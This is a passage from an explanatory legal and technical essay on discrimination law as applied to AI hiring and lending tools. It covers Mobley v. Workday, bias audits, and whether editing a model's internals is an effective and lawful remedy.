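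Courts sometimes attribute one person's bias to an employer whose final decision-maker was unbiased. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), a manager dismissed an army reservist after hostile supervisors made false accusations against him, and the Supreme Court held that the hospital could be liable. But the supervisors intended to get him dismissed. A screening model that passes a skewed list to an unbiased recruiter plays the same role without anyone having intended harm.

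There is also a practical objection: if any use of sex counted as intentional discrimination, an employer could face damages for an effect of one-tenth of a percentage point that appeared only after a million paired tests. The employer could not defend itself by showing that the screener was job-related. The reply is that the employer would face claims only from people whose answers actually changed. Still, courts may hesitate to call a company an intentional discriminator over an effect it could not reasonably have found.

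### Proxies

A proxy for a protected trait makes intent harder to judge, because the employer can say that the model used it as a factor in its own right. In *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993), a company dismissed a 62-year-old a few weeks before his pension was due to vest. The Supreme Court held that years of service and age are distinct, so dismissing someone to avoid paying a pension isn't necessarily age discrimination. It left open whether an employer that uses pension status as a stand-in for age is discriminating by age.

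The same question arises when a screening model marks down graduates of a historically Black college, because it may have learned that they sell less or it may treat the college as a sign of race. An expert could use an edit like the one in Karvonen and Marks's college test to argue that the college mattered as a proxy for race, but the result wouldn't show that anyone chose the proxy for that reason.

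The hardest case seems to be one in which nobody knows what the model has learned. In the Workday litigation, Judge Rita Lin asked the company about a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells employers a tool that rejects every graduate of a historically Black college, without telling them. Workday's lawyer accepted that a claim of intentional discrimination against the employers could succeed only if they knew. The judge concluded that unless the law also reached the vendor, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. The vendor in her hypothetical could be held liable because it knew what the tool did. If the model had instead picked up the pattern in training and nobody had looked, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination, even if the law reached vendors.

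### What an audit changes

An audit can end that ignorance, but its legal effect depends on what it finds. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), from the same case, follows appeals court rulings that knowing a policy has adverse consequences for a group does not prove an employer's intent. If an audit reports only that 25% of men and 18% of women pass, the employer has learned about consequences, much like the Massachusetts legislature.

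If an audit shows that the same résumé passes under Greg's name and fails under Emily's, the employer knows that its screener treats people differently by sex. An employer that keeps using the screener after that is in much the same position as the utility in *Manhart*. A finding that a probe can read applicants' sex from the model's activations has almost no legal importance, since the same would be true of nearly any capable language model.

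A Stanford AI Lab guide to discrimination law describes three kinds of evidence for disparate treatment: comparisons of similar individuals, statistics, and direct evidence of motive. Direct evidence includes an employer's failure to correct practices that it knew, or should have known, were discriminatory. The guide suggests that if a company knows a pretrained language model represents some groups in stereotyped ways, and builds a hiring tool on it without any constraint, the stereotypes can serve as direct evidence of motive.

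That goes too far if the company knows only about the representations. Gemma's mortgage decisions and the surname study described earlier both show that a model can contain an association that doesn't affect its decisions. A company that knows the underlying model contains a stereotype has good reason to test the hiring tool. Ignoring a test that shows the stereotype affects the tool's decisions would be much better evidence of motive.

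An employer that ignores an audit can also owe more in damages if it loses in court. Title VII allows punitive damages when an employer discriminates intentionally with malice or reckless indifference to a person's federally protected rights, and an ignored report of unequal treatment would help to prove that indifference.

An employer that thinks it safer not to test its tools for bias remains exposed to disparate-impact claims, which don't depend on what it knew. Some states also give employers a reason to test. California's regulations let courts consider an employer's testing, and a Connecticut law now lets the state's human rights commission weigh evidence of anti-bias testing, but testing doesn't guarantee protection in either state. According to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), the Connecticut law also provides that, from 1 October 2026, using an automated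 tool is no defence to a discrimination claim.

### Why the federal turn to intent makes the question weightier

For decades, how biased software was classified mattered less because a claimant who couldn't prove intent could claim disparate impact instead, with federal help. When Workday asked the court to dismiss the case against it, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported the lead plaintiff. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the agency relied on guidance about algorithms that it later deleted. In September 2025 the agency told its staff to close every disparate-impact investigation.

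One of the people affected was Leah Cross, a former Amazon delivery driver who alleged that high quotas left no time for bathroom breaks and that this harmed women more than men. She sued the agency for dropping her case. In November 2025 a federal judge in Washington ruled that she lacked standing to challenge the agency's choice of investigations but could still sue Amazon, according to *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, by the law firm partners Maatman, Brown and Underwood. Applicants in her position can go to court, but they must gather the evidence themselves.

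Federal agencies still have a reason to act on a model's use of race if it counts as disparate treatment, but they have largely stopped investigating cases that count only as disparate impact. The Office of Legal Counsel accepts disparate impact only as a way of exposing probable intent. It relies on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court limited a section of the Voting Rights Act to circumstances that create a strong inference of intentional discrimination. *Callais* concerned electoral maps and a different statute, so courts don't have to apply it to hiring, but some may.

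The Office even finds intent in a fable that the Supreme Court mentioned in *Griggs*, about a stork and a fox offered milk that only one of them can drink. It reads the fable to mean that whoever offered the milk knew one of them couldn't drink it and wanted that result. An employer that rents a biased model without knowing it is biased has no such intent, so on this theory it could reject thousands of women for no good reason and avoid liability.

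Evidence from inside a model could help a claimant meet parts of the Office's test. An edit that closes the gap would support her claim that the screener, rather than a difference between the men and women who applied, caused the disparity. The Office also accepts that refusing an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity can support an inference of intent. If a vendor learned that its model used sex and declined to install an available correction that didn't reduce accuracy, the refusal would be stronger evidence of the vendor's intent than anything in the activations.

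The Office maintains that disparate-impact protection also covers majority groups, including White men, though some scholars disagree. A White man rejected by a screener like the models Karvonen and Marks tested might therefore be the one who gets an American court to decide whether a model's use of race is intentional.

### What enforcers have asked for

There is little established law because many cases end in a settlement, where the company agrees to terms without a court deciding what the law requires. Chien and colleagues found 15 civil actions by searching two legal databases, agency records and the web. Of the 13 they summarise in the body of the paper, six had reached settlements by May 2025.

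The actions also show that enforcers can build a case without explaining how a model works. Massachusetts tenants sued SafeRent over a score that landlords used to screen applicants. The score relied on credit histories, which tend to be worse for Black, Hispanic and low-income applicants. The tenants also argued that credit history was a poor guide for people with housing vouchers, because the government guarantees their monthly rent. That argument gave a reason why the disparity was unjustified, which a probe could not have supplied. SafeRent settled for $2.28 million and agreed to change how it screened people with vouchers.

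Mortgage applicants suing Navy Federal Credit Union drew on research that used data lenders must publish by law. The Federal Trade Commission's complaint against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid concerned facial recognition that wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. One stored image produced more than 900 alerts in five days. The settlement banned Rite Aid from using the technology for five years.

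New York's financial regulator came closest to asking how individual decisions were made. After complaints that the Apple Card gave women less credit, it examined each complainant's file, and the bank could name the factors behind every decision, such as income and missed payments. The regulator also ran regressions, which compare outcomes while holding other factors constant, and found no unlawful discrimination. It looked beyond group totals but did not need to examine the model's internal computations. A bank using a large neural network might have found the decisions harder to explain.

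Chien and colleagues write that courts generally want a disparity that is statistically and practically significant, and evidence that the challenged practice caused it. The methods Chien and colleagues list use inputs, outputs and records, such as paired tests, regressions and checks for variables that correlate with race. Missing records can be a more basic obstacle than lack of access to a model's weights. Allstate settled a case over its insurance pricing but could not notify the affected minority customers, because it had no record of its customers' race.

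### *Mobley v. Workday*

The Workday case is the fullest test so far of these questions for hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

The 2024 order held that Workday could be liable as its customers' agent. Mobley alleged that Workday's tools recommended some applicants and rejected others, which employers traditionally do themselves, and the judge saw no reason to treat software differently from a human recruiter in that role. By contrast, a spreadsheet's developer doesn't become an employer's agent when the employer uses the spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, because the developer takes no part in choosing whom to hire.

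Mobley's disparate-impact claims survived on allegations that anyone could understand. The judge accepted the screening tools as the specific employment practice, although they varied between employers, because Mobley plausibly alleged that they shared a common component. His long series of rejections from many industries suggested a disparity, and their timing suggested that software had caused it. He could also cite published research on biased training data and Amazon's abandoned tool. These allegations were only enough to let the case proceed, and he will have to prove them at trial.

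Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination against Workday failed. The judge accepted that Workday's tools could plausibly have inferred his race from his degree from Morehouse, a historically Black men's college, and his age from his graduation in 1995, and that the tools plausibly had a disparate impact. But even together, the alleged encoding of race and age and the disparate impact did not suggest that Workday intended the result. Mobley may ask to restore the claims if discovery produces evidence of intent.

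In May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its bias tests, the records that would help the plaintiffs most, because the company's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. The law firm Houston Harbaugh notes that the ruling protects the data, the testing code and the results. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Workday did not waive the privilege by mentioning its testing in a public fact sheet.

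The plaintiffs also failed to get data on applicants to Workday's customers, because Workday had no right to demand it. Some of those customers had responded to subpoenas by telling the plaintiffs to ask Workday. The magistrate judge did order Workday to produce reports on the makeup of its own workforce. Workday uses the same tools to hire, so the reports could show whether it knew of potential disparities.

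Lawyers have advised employers to audit through counsel for this reason, and the ruling suggests the advice works. The ruling also weakens the idea that audits create knowledge a claimant can use. An internal test proving that a model penalised older applicants might stay in a lawyer's file, while the applicants had to use workforce totals to infer what the company knew. None of the disputes that Maatman and colleagues describe was about whether the plaintiffs' own experts could run new tests on the models. Courts have ordered comparable access elsewhere. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court let a criminal defendant's experts inspect the source code of DNA-matching software under a protective order.

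On 22 June 2026 Judge Lin ruled on a further motion to dismiss. Under California law, a vendor that carries out regulated hiring activities for an employer is directly liable for its own conduct, so the claims don't depend on proving that Workday's customers broke the law. The claims can also cover applicants outside California, because Workday allegedly runs its tools from California. The judge let one plaintiff argue that the software used signs of medical leave or recovery as proxies for disability. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) gives gaps in employment as an example of such signs. If that argument succeeds, software that penalizes career breaks could expose its vendor to disability claims as well as sex claims.

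Workday denies the allegations. "Our technology looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits", the company told reporters, adding that it tests its products rigorously. But looking only at qualifications doesn't rule out discrimination if those qualifications carry information about age or race, and the plaintiffs can't examine the company's tests.

The collective action over age, which the court provisionally approved in 2025, now includes more than 15,000 applicants. Mills reports that on 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to split it into individual suits, with a hearing due on 9 March 2027. If the applicants have to sue individually, each will need to show how the software treated them personally. That would make reruns of individual applications more valuable, but few rejected applicants could pay an expert to do them.

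### Whether race can be a cause

All these arguments assume that race can cause a decision. Some statisticians doubt this because they reserve the word "cause" for things an experimenter could change, and nobody can assign a person a different race. The usual solution is to study the decision-maker's perception of race instead. Researchers then estimate:

E[Y(D = b, X = x) − Y(D = w, X = x)]

Y is the decision, D is the applicant's race as the decision-maker perceives it, either Black (b) or White (w), X is everything else in the file, and E is the average over applicants. A paired test estimates this by using the same résumé under two different names.

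In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) argue that the formula hides a difficult choice. When people perceive someone's race, they also form beliefs about things like income or criminal record, and these can be part of what perceiving race means. Holding those beliefs constant removes part of the effect, but letting them vary includes things that others would call separate from race. Choosing between them requires a view about what race is and what fair treatment demands. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to state and defend these views, because complex statistics can make a moral judgment look like a measurement. They don't conclude that tests for discrimination are impossible.

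Three tests of the résumé screener give different results. Changing only the name lowers women's pass rate by one percentage point. Changing the name and the clubs lowers it by three. Changing both and adding the career breaks that more women than men have taken lowers it by seven. Each figure could be called the effect of sex, and more data won't show which one the law should use.

Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua (2022), in *On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning*, are more optimistic about separating such effects. They diagram the routes by which an attribute can influence a decision, and they treat direct influence as always discriminatory. They accept influence through another factor if that factor explains the decision, as relevant experience might, but not if it is only a proxy for the attribute, such as a home address.

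They illustrate this with graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, when the university admitted 44% of male applicants and 34% of female applicants. Within departments the rates were roughly equal, so the gap came from men and women applying to different departments. Whether this was discrimination depends on whether choice of department is a fair explanation. Binkyte and colleagues would ask experts in the field to classify such factors. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would presumably answer that classifying them requires the same moral judgment.

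An auditor can't change a person's race, but when software screens résumés, the auditor can change any word and know exactly what the software received differently. A human recruiter might also have noticed something the auditor didn't intend to change. In either case, the auditor still has to decide which words to treat as part of race.

An auditor who looks inside the model still has to make that decision. Ahsan and Wallace found a feature for Black patients that was also active on mentions of cocaine, gunshot wounds and incarceration. If a model represents race together with such associations, an edit that removes the feature removes them too. The auditor then has to decide whether the model used race or information that a fair decision-maker could consider, and can't determine this from the activations.

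## Whether editing a model's internals is an effective and lawful remedy

An auditor who can't say exactly what a model treats as race can still test whether an edited copy works as well with a smaller gap between groups. A copy that does is a less discriminatory alternative, and a claimant can win at the third step of a disparate-impact case if the employer refuses to adopt it. Few claimants can build such a model, so companies that search for alternatives to their own models have most of the practical experience.

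### How lenders search for less discriminatory models

American lenders probably have the longest experience of this. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, outside vendors and regulators about how lenders test and correct their models. Most described a method called drop-one, in which a team removes one input, retrains the model and checks whether the gap between groups shrinks. This often disappoints, and Gillis's mortgage experiment suggests that is because combinations of the remaining inputs still carry information about race. A few lenders went much further and built thousands of candidate models with different designs, then chose the fairest one whose performance was within 1% or 2% of the target.

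The result can depend on that tolerance. Suppose a lender measures a model's performance by AUC, which here is the chance that the model ranks a borrower who repaid above one who defaulted.

| Model | AUC | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.800 | 50% | 36% | 0.72 |
| A | 0.798 | 50% | 37% | 0.74 |
| B | 0.795 | 49% | 41% | 0.84 |
| C | 0.780 | 48% | 44% | 0.92 |

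A lender that accepts no loss of performance keeps the original. One that accepts a 1% loss can choose B, and one that accepts 2.5% can choose C.

Some lenders in the study accepted no loss in model performance. One interviewee said that modellers often treated a change of 0.000001 in AUC as meaningful. Another pointed out that companies let their models get 2.5% or 5% worse with age before retraining them, and asked why they couldn't tolerate the same loss to reduce a disparity. A claimant could ask the same question in court, but under the Office of Legal Counsel's reading of the law, the lender could answer that any loss makes the alternative less effective.

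Many lenders also kept the people who build models away from data on borrowers' race, because they feared that using it in development would count as disparate treatment. Modellers might be told to change a model without seeing the analysis that showed why. One institution gave them a tool that estimated a model's bias, but limited how often they could run it in case they used it to infer borrowers' race. When the fair lending team found a better model, business executives could reject it.

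The people Black and colleagues interviewed said they worried more about regulators' examinations than about lawsuits. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has since removed disparate impact from Regulation B, so some lenders may now search less. The interviews didn't include anyone at a smaller lender.

### Showing that an alternative exists without building it

A claimant usually has neither the company's data nor its computers. In *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025) therefore propose that she show, without training a model of the same size, that a better one is possible. They use the Pareto frontier, a curve that gives the best performance a model can reach at each level of disparity. If the company's model is far from the curve, another model could perform as well with less disparity.

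Finding the curve normally means training many models as large as the disputed one. Cen and colleagues derived a formula for how it shifts as models and training sets grow. The claimant could train as few as seven small models, fit the formula to their results and calculate the curve for a large model. She would need test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the size of the disputed model and its training set, but not the model's weights.

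Suppose the employer's model has a gap of 12 percentage points, and the formula predicts that a model of the same size could perform as well with a gap of 7. That would be evidence that the employer could have avoided 5 points of the disparity. The formula helps claimants more than employers because it gives an upper limit on the error of the best models. Claimants can use it to show that a model with more error than the limit has room to improve, but an employer whose model matches the limit can't use it to rule out a better alternative.

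The method so far covers one measure of performance and one of fairness (equal selection rates), and the experiments used synthetic data. A judge might also doubt that an employer can "refuse to adopt" a point on a curve. The Office of Legal Counsel would require "particular evidence" that an alternative is available. The estimate might be more useful earlier in a case, as a reason for the court to order access to the model.

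An internal edit would give the claimant a more definite remedy, a modified copy of the model that both sides can run. It might also avoid a difficulty that Xiang anticipates for claimants in *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias*, which is that correcting a model for bias will generally reduce its measured accuracy because developers optimise it for the employer's objective. But nobody trained a rented language model to predict this employer's sales, so removing its reaction to names might not reduce its accuracy.

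### How well internal edits work

Karvonen and Marks's edit brought average gaps in hiring decisions below 2.5 percentage points. Other researchers have had more mixed results.

In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) gave two small open models short, invented profiles of university and job applicants, with names that suggested their race. Instructing the models to be fair did not help. One instruction not to discriminate more than doubled Gemma 2B's bias in hiring, and several other instructions made it reject everyone.

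The researchers then looked for a "race subspace" in the activations, a set of directions that together carry the effect of race. They trained it so that copying one applicant's values in the subspace into another applicant's run would have the same effect as swapping their names. In Gemma, the two operations gave the same answer up to 85% of the time. To correct the model, they replaced every applicant's values in the subspace with an average.

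| Gemma's acceptance rate | Asian | Black | Latino | White | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions, before | 58.0% | 49.8% | 51.8% | 62.0% | 13.5 |
| Admissions, after | 59.5% | 62.8% | 61.8% | 57.5% | 5.8 |
| Hiring, before | 63.8% | 62.0% | 62.3% | 69.5% | 8.6 |
| Hiring, after | 66.0% | 67.5% | 67.3% | 66.0% | 5.3 |

The bias score measures how much the answers for one set of qualifications vary among the four races. It is 0 if all four get the same answer and 50 if two get a "yes" and two a "no". The edit cut the score by about 57% in admissions and 38% in hiring. But in admissions it also turned a 12-point advantage for White applicants over Black applicants into a 5-point disadvantage. A rejected White applicant could use a paired test as evidence against the edited model.

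The edit transferred poorly. When Nguyen and Tan rewrote the admissions profiles as bulleted lists, the edit cut Gemma's overall acceptance rate from 41% to 4%. The bias score fell by two-thirds because a model that rejects nearly everyone hardly distinguishes between races. An auditor who reported only that score would have called the edit a success. An edit learned from admissions did reduce bias in hiring by 63%, but deleting a random subspace of the same size reduced it by 46%, so much of the improvement may have had little to do with race. In Llama 3.2 3B, the other model, the edit cut bias by 32% in admissions and failed in hiring.

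Cook and Kazinnik (2025) found similar results for mortgage decisions in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*. They submitted 197 simulated applications to five open models, presenting each applicant once as Black and once as White, and asked what interest rate to offer. They built a steering vector from pairs of sentences that differed only in the person's race, then searched for the strength that brought the two rates closest together. This reduced the average difference by 33% across models and tests, and by about 70% at most.

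In the best case, the average difference fell from 14 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) to 3.9. On a loan of $285,000, the average in the simulation, this reduces the difference in the first year's interest from about $400 to $110. The model still offered different rates in 19 of the 197 pairs, down from 52, and no model in any test offered equal rates in every pair. In one test, the average difference fell by almost half but the number of pairs with different rates rose from 58 to 72, so the edit must have created a difference in at least 14 pairs that the model had previously treated equally. Cook and Kazinnik also chose the strength of the edit using the same applications they report results for, so the gains on new applications could be smaller.

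Ma, Salinas and colleagues (2025) tested pruning, which means switching off parts of a network, in *Breaking Down Bias*. They asked Llama-3-8B how much a buyer should offer for various products, changing only the seller's name. Across ten products chosen for their large gaps, the prices it suggested averaged 0.59 standard deviations lower for sellers with Black-sounding names. They then identified neurons that ranked among the most influential for Black-sounding names but not for White-sounding ones, and set them to zero.

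| Where the researchers identified the neurons | Average gap after pruning |
|---|---|
| No pruning | −0.59 |
| The same product | +0.07 |
| The nine other products | −0.20 |
| Other situations, such as financial decisions | −0.37 |

Pruning almost eliminated the gap when the researchers chose the neurons for the exact question they were testing. When they used neurons chosen for other situations, more than 60% of the gap remained. The pruned model still gave plausible prices at least 98% of the time, but that is little evidence of how well it performs other tasks.

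### Who is in a position to repair a model

Ma and colleagues conclude that no universal "bias neuron" exists and that the law should hold deployers responsible for bias in how they use a model. Julian Nyarko, one of the researchers, says in Stanford Law School's *Bias in Large Language Models—and Who Should Be Held Accountable* that bias "shifts depending on context". He also sees good reasons to hold developers accountable for some of the harm their models cause.

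The experiment is a good reason to make deployers test, because only the employer knows its final instructions, job advertisements and cut-off, and a developer can't anticipate them all. It is a weaker reason to leave the repair to deployers, because an employer that rents a model can't access its neurons to prune them and would depend on the vendor or developer to fix any fault it found. A claimant might also struggle to show that the employer refused an alternative that only the vendor could install. This is one reason the ruling that Workday could be liable as its customers' agent matters.

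The result also comes from one model and one pruning method, and hiring was not among the four kinds of situation tested. Karvonen and Marks's directions did transfer from artificial scenarios to real résumés, so how well a repair transfers may depend on the method as much as on the bias.

### Whether the edit is itself discrimination

Affine editing and Nguyen and Tan's averaging need race labels only to build the edit. The finished edit applies the same calculation to every applicant, without being given anyone's race. Cook and Kazinnik instead applied their vector to either the Black or the White applicants' files, whichever made the rates more similar. A lender that copied them would have to know each applicant's race and process the application differently because of it, which is hard to distinguish from disparate treatment. In hiring, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 also forbids employers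 to adjust scores on employment-related tests, or otherwise alter the results, on the basis of race or sex.

Even an edit that treats everyone alike may be unlawful if the reason for it is race. The precedent is *Ricci*, in which New Haven discarded every candidate's firefighter exam results because of the racial pattern in them. The Office of Legal Counsel draws a broad rule from this case, that a neutral action meant to alter racial balance is intentional discrimination against the group that loses by it. If a vendor sees that too few Black applicants pass, builds an edit from race labels and keeps it because more of them now pass, a White applicant who lost a place as a result would have a claim under the Office's view. But the Office relies partly on a dissent by Justice Alito, and the Montgomery County schools case may show whether a majority of the Court agrees.

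The vendor could reply that the model was already discriminating. If a paired test shows that applicants' names change its answers, the edit stops the model from treating applicants differently by race, and nobody has a right to an interview they got only because of a White-sounding name. The Office itself includes blind auditions among the selection procedures it presumes to be job-related. An orchestra that puts up a screen because it suspects the judges of favouring men has sex in mind, but the screen hides men and women alike.

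Xiang develops this defence in detail. She doesn't read *Ricci* as a general ban on correcting a model after training. The firefighters had spent time and money preparing for the exam, whereas people rarely make an effort to supply an algorithm with data, and companies often modify algorithms after deployment. The Court also didn't object to the racially balanced panels that New Haven had assembled for its exam, and it said that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to be fair to all races.

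Xiang also argues that a method can use data on a protected attribute and still be neutral if it cancels the attribute's effect. Her example is a company whose managers promoted women less often than equally qualified men. The company could model how the managers made promotion decisions about men, apply that model to the women's records, and train a promotion algorithm on the corrected history. The company would use sex to correct the data, but the algorithm would not use it to make decisions about future employees. Even so, Xiang calls it "very ambiguous" how the Court would view an attempt to correct an algorithm's disparate impact before anyone sued. She wrote this in 2021, before the Court ended race-conscious university admissions.

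The Office's rule is also hard to reconcile with its view that refusing an equally effective alternative can be a sign of intent to discriminate. If adopting that alternative to reduce a disparity were also discrimination, the employer would risk liability either way.

A workable rule would distinguish edits that remove an effect of race or sex from edits that aim at a particular result for a group. In the earlier screener example, a woman's name lowers the pass rate by one percentage point, while the total gap between men's and women's pass rates, including the effect of career breaks, is seven points. A vendor could adjust its edit until swapping the name no longer changes any answers. The gap would shrink to about six points, and no man would do worse than a woman with the same résumé. If the vendor instead adjusted the edit until men and women passed at the same rate, it would have to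 give women an advantage to offset their career breaks. Some men would then fail with résumés that passed under a woman's name. The first edit is much easier to defend. If career breaks don't predict sales, the employer can address the remaining gap by dropping the penalty for them for both men and women.

The timing of an edit also matters. A vendor that builds an edit from invented names, checks it with paired tests and installs it before release doesn't take a result away from anyone or need to know any real applicant's race. An employer that rescores last month's applicants after seeing the totals by race is much closer to what New Haven did.

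Some lenders already make a similar distinction. One engineer told Black and colleagues that the company's lawyers had approved using demographic data to compare models after training because nobody was interfering with the models directly. Black and colleagues found that fear of disparate-treatment claims kept many lenders using the drop-one method, though they reject the view that the law rules out stronger methods. The new Regulation B could add to that fear. It includes a comment on proxies designed to advantage a group, which a court might apply to a model edit meant to raise approvals for Black borrowers.

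Lawyers and scholars told Bloomberg Government that they see the Office's opinion as groundwork for asking the Supreme Court to revisit *Griggs*. If the Court ended disparate-impact liability for race, a Black claimant could no longer win under Title VII by offering a better model. An edit would still matter if it stopped a model from treating people differently by race, which the ban on disparate treatment would continue to prohibit.

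European law seems to permit corrections more readily, as the AI Act's duty to act on biased data suggests, but it also limits them. In *Kalanke* (1995), the EU's Court of Justice rejected a rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men in jobs where women were under-represented. A corrected screener that passed Emily and rejected Greg on the same résumé could face the same objection.
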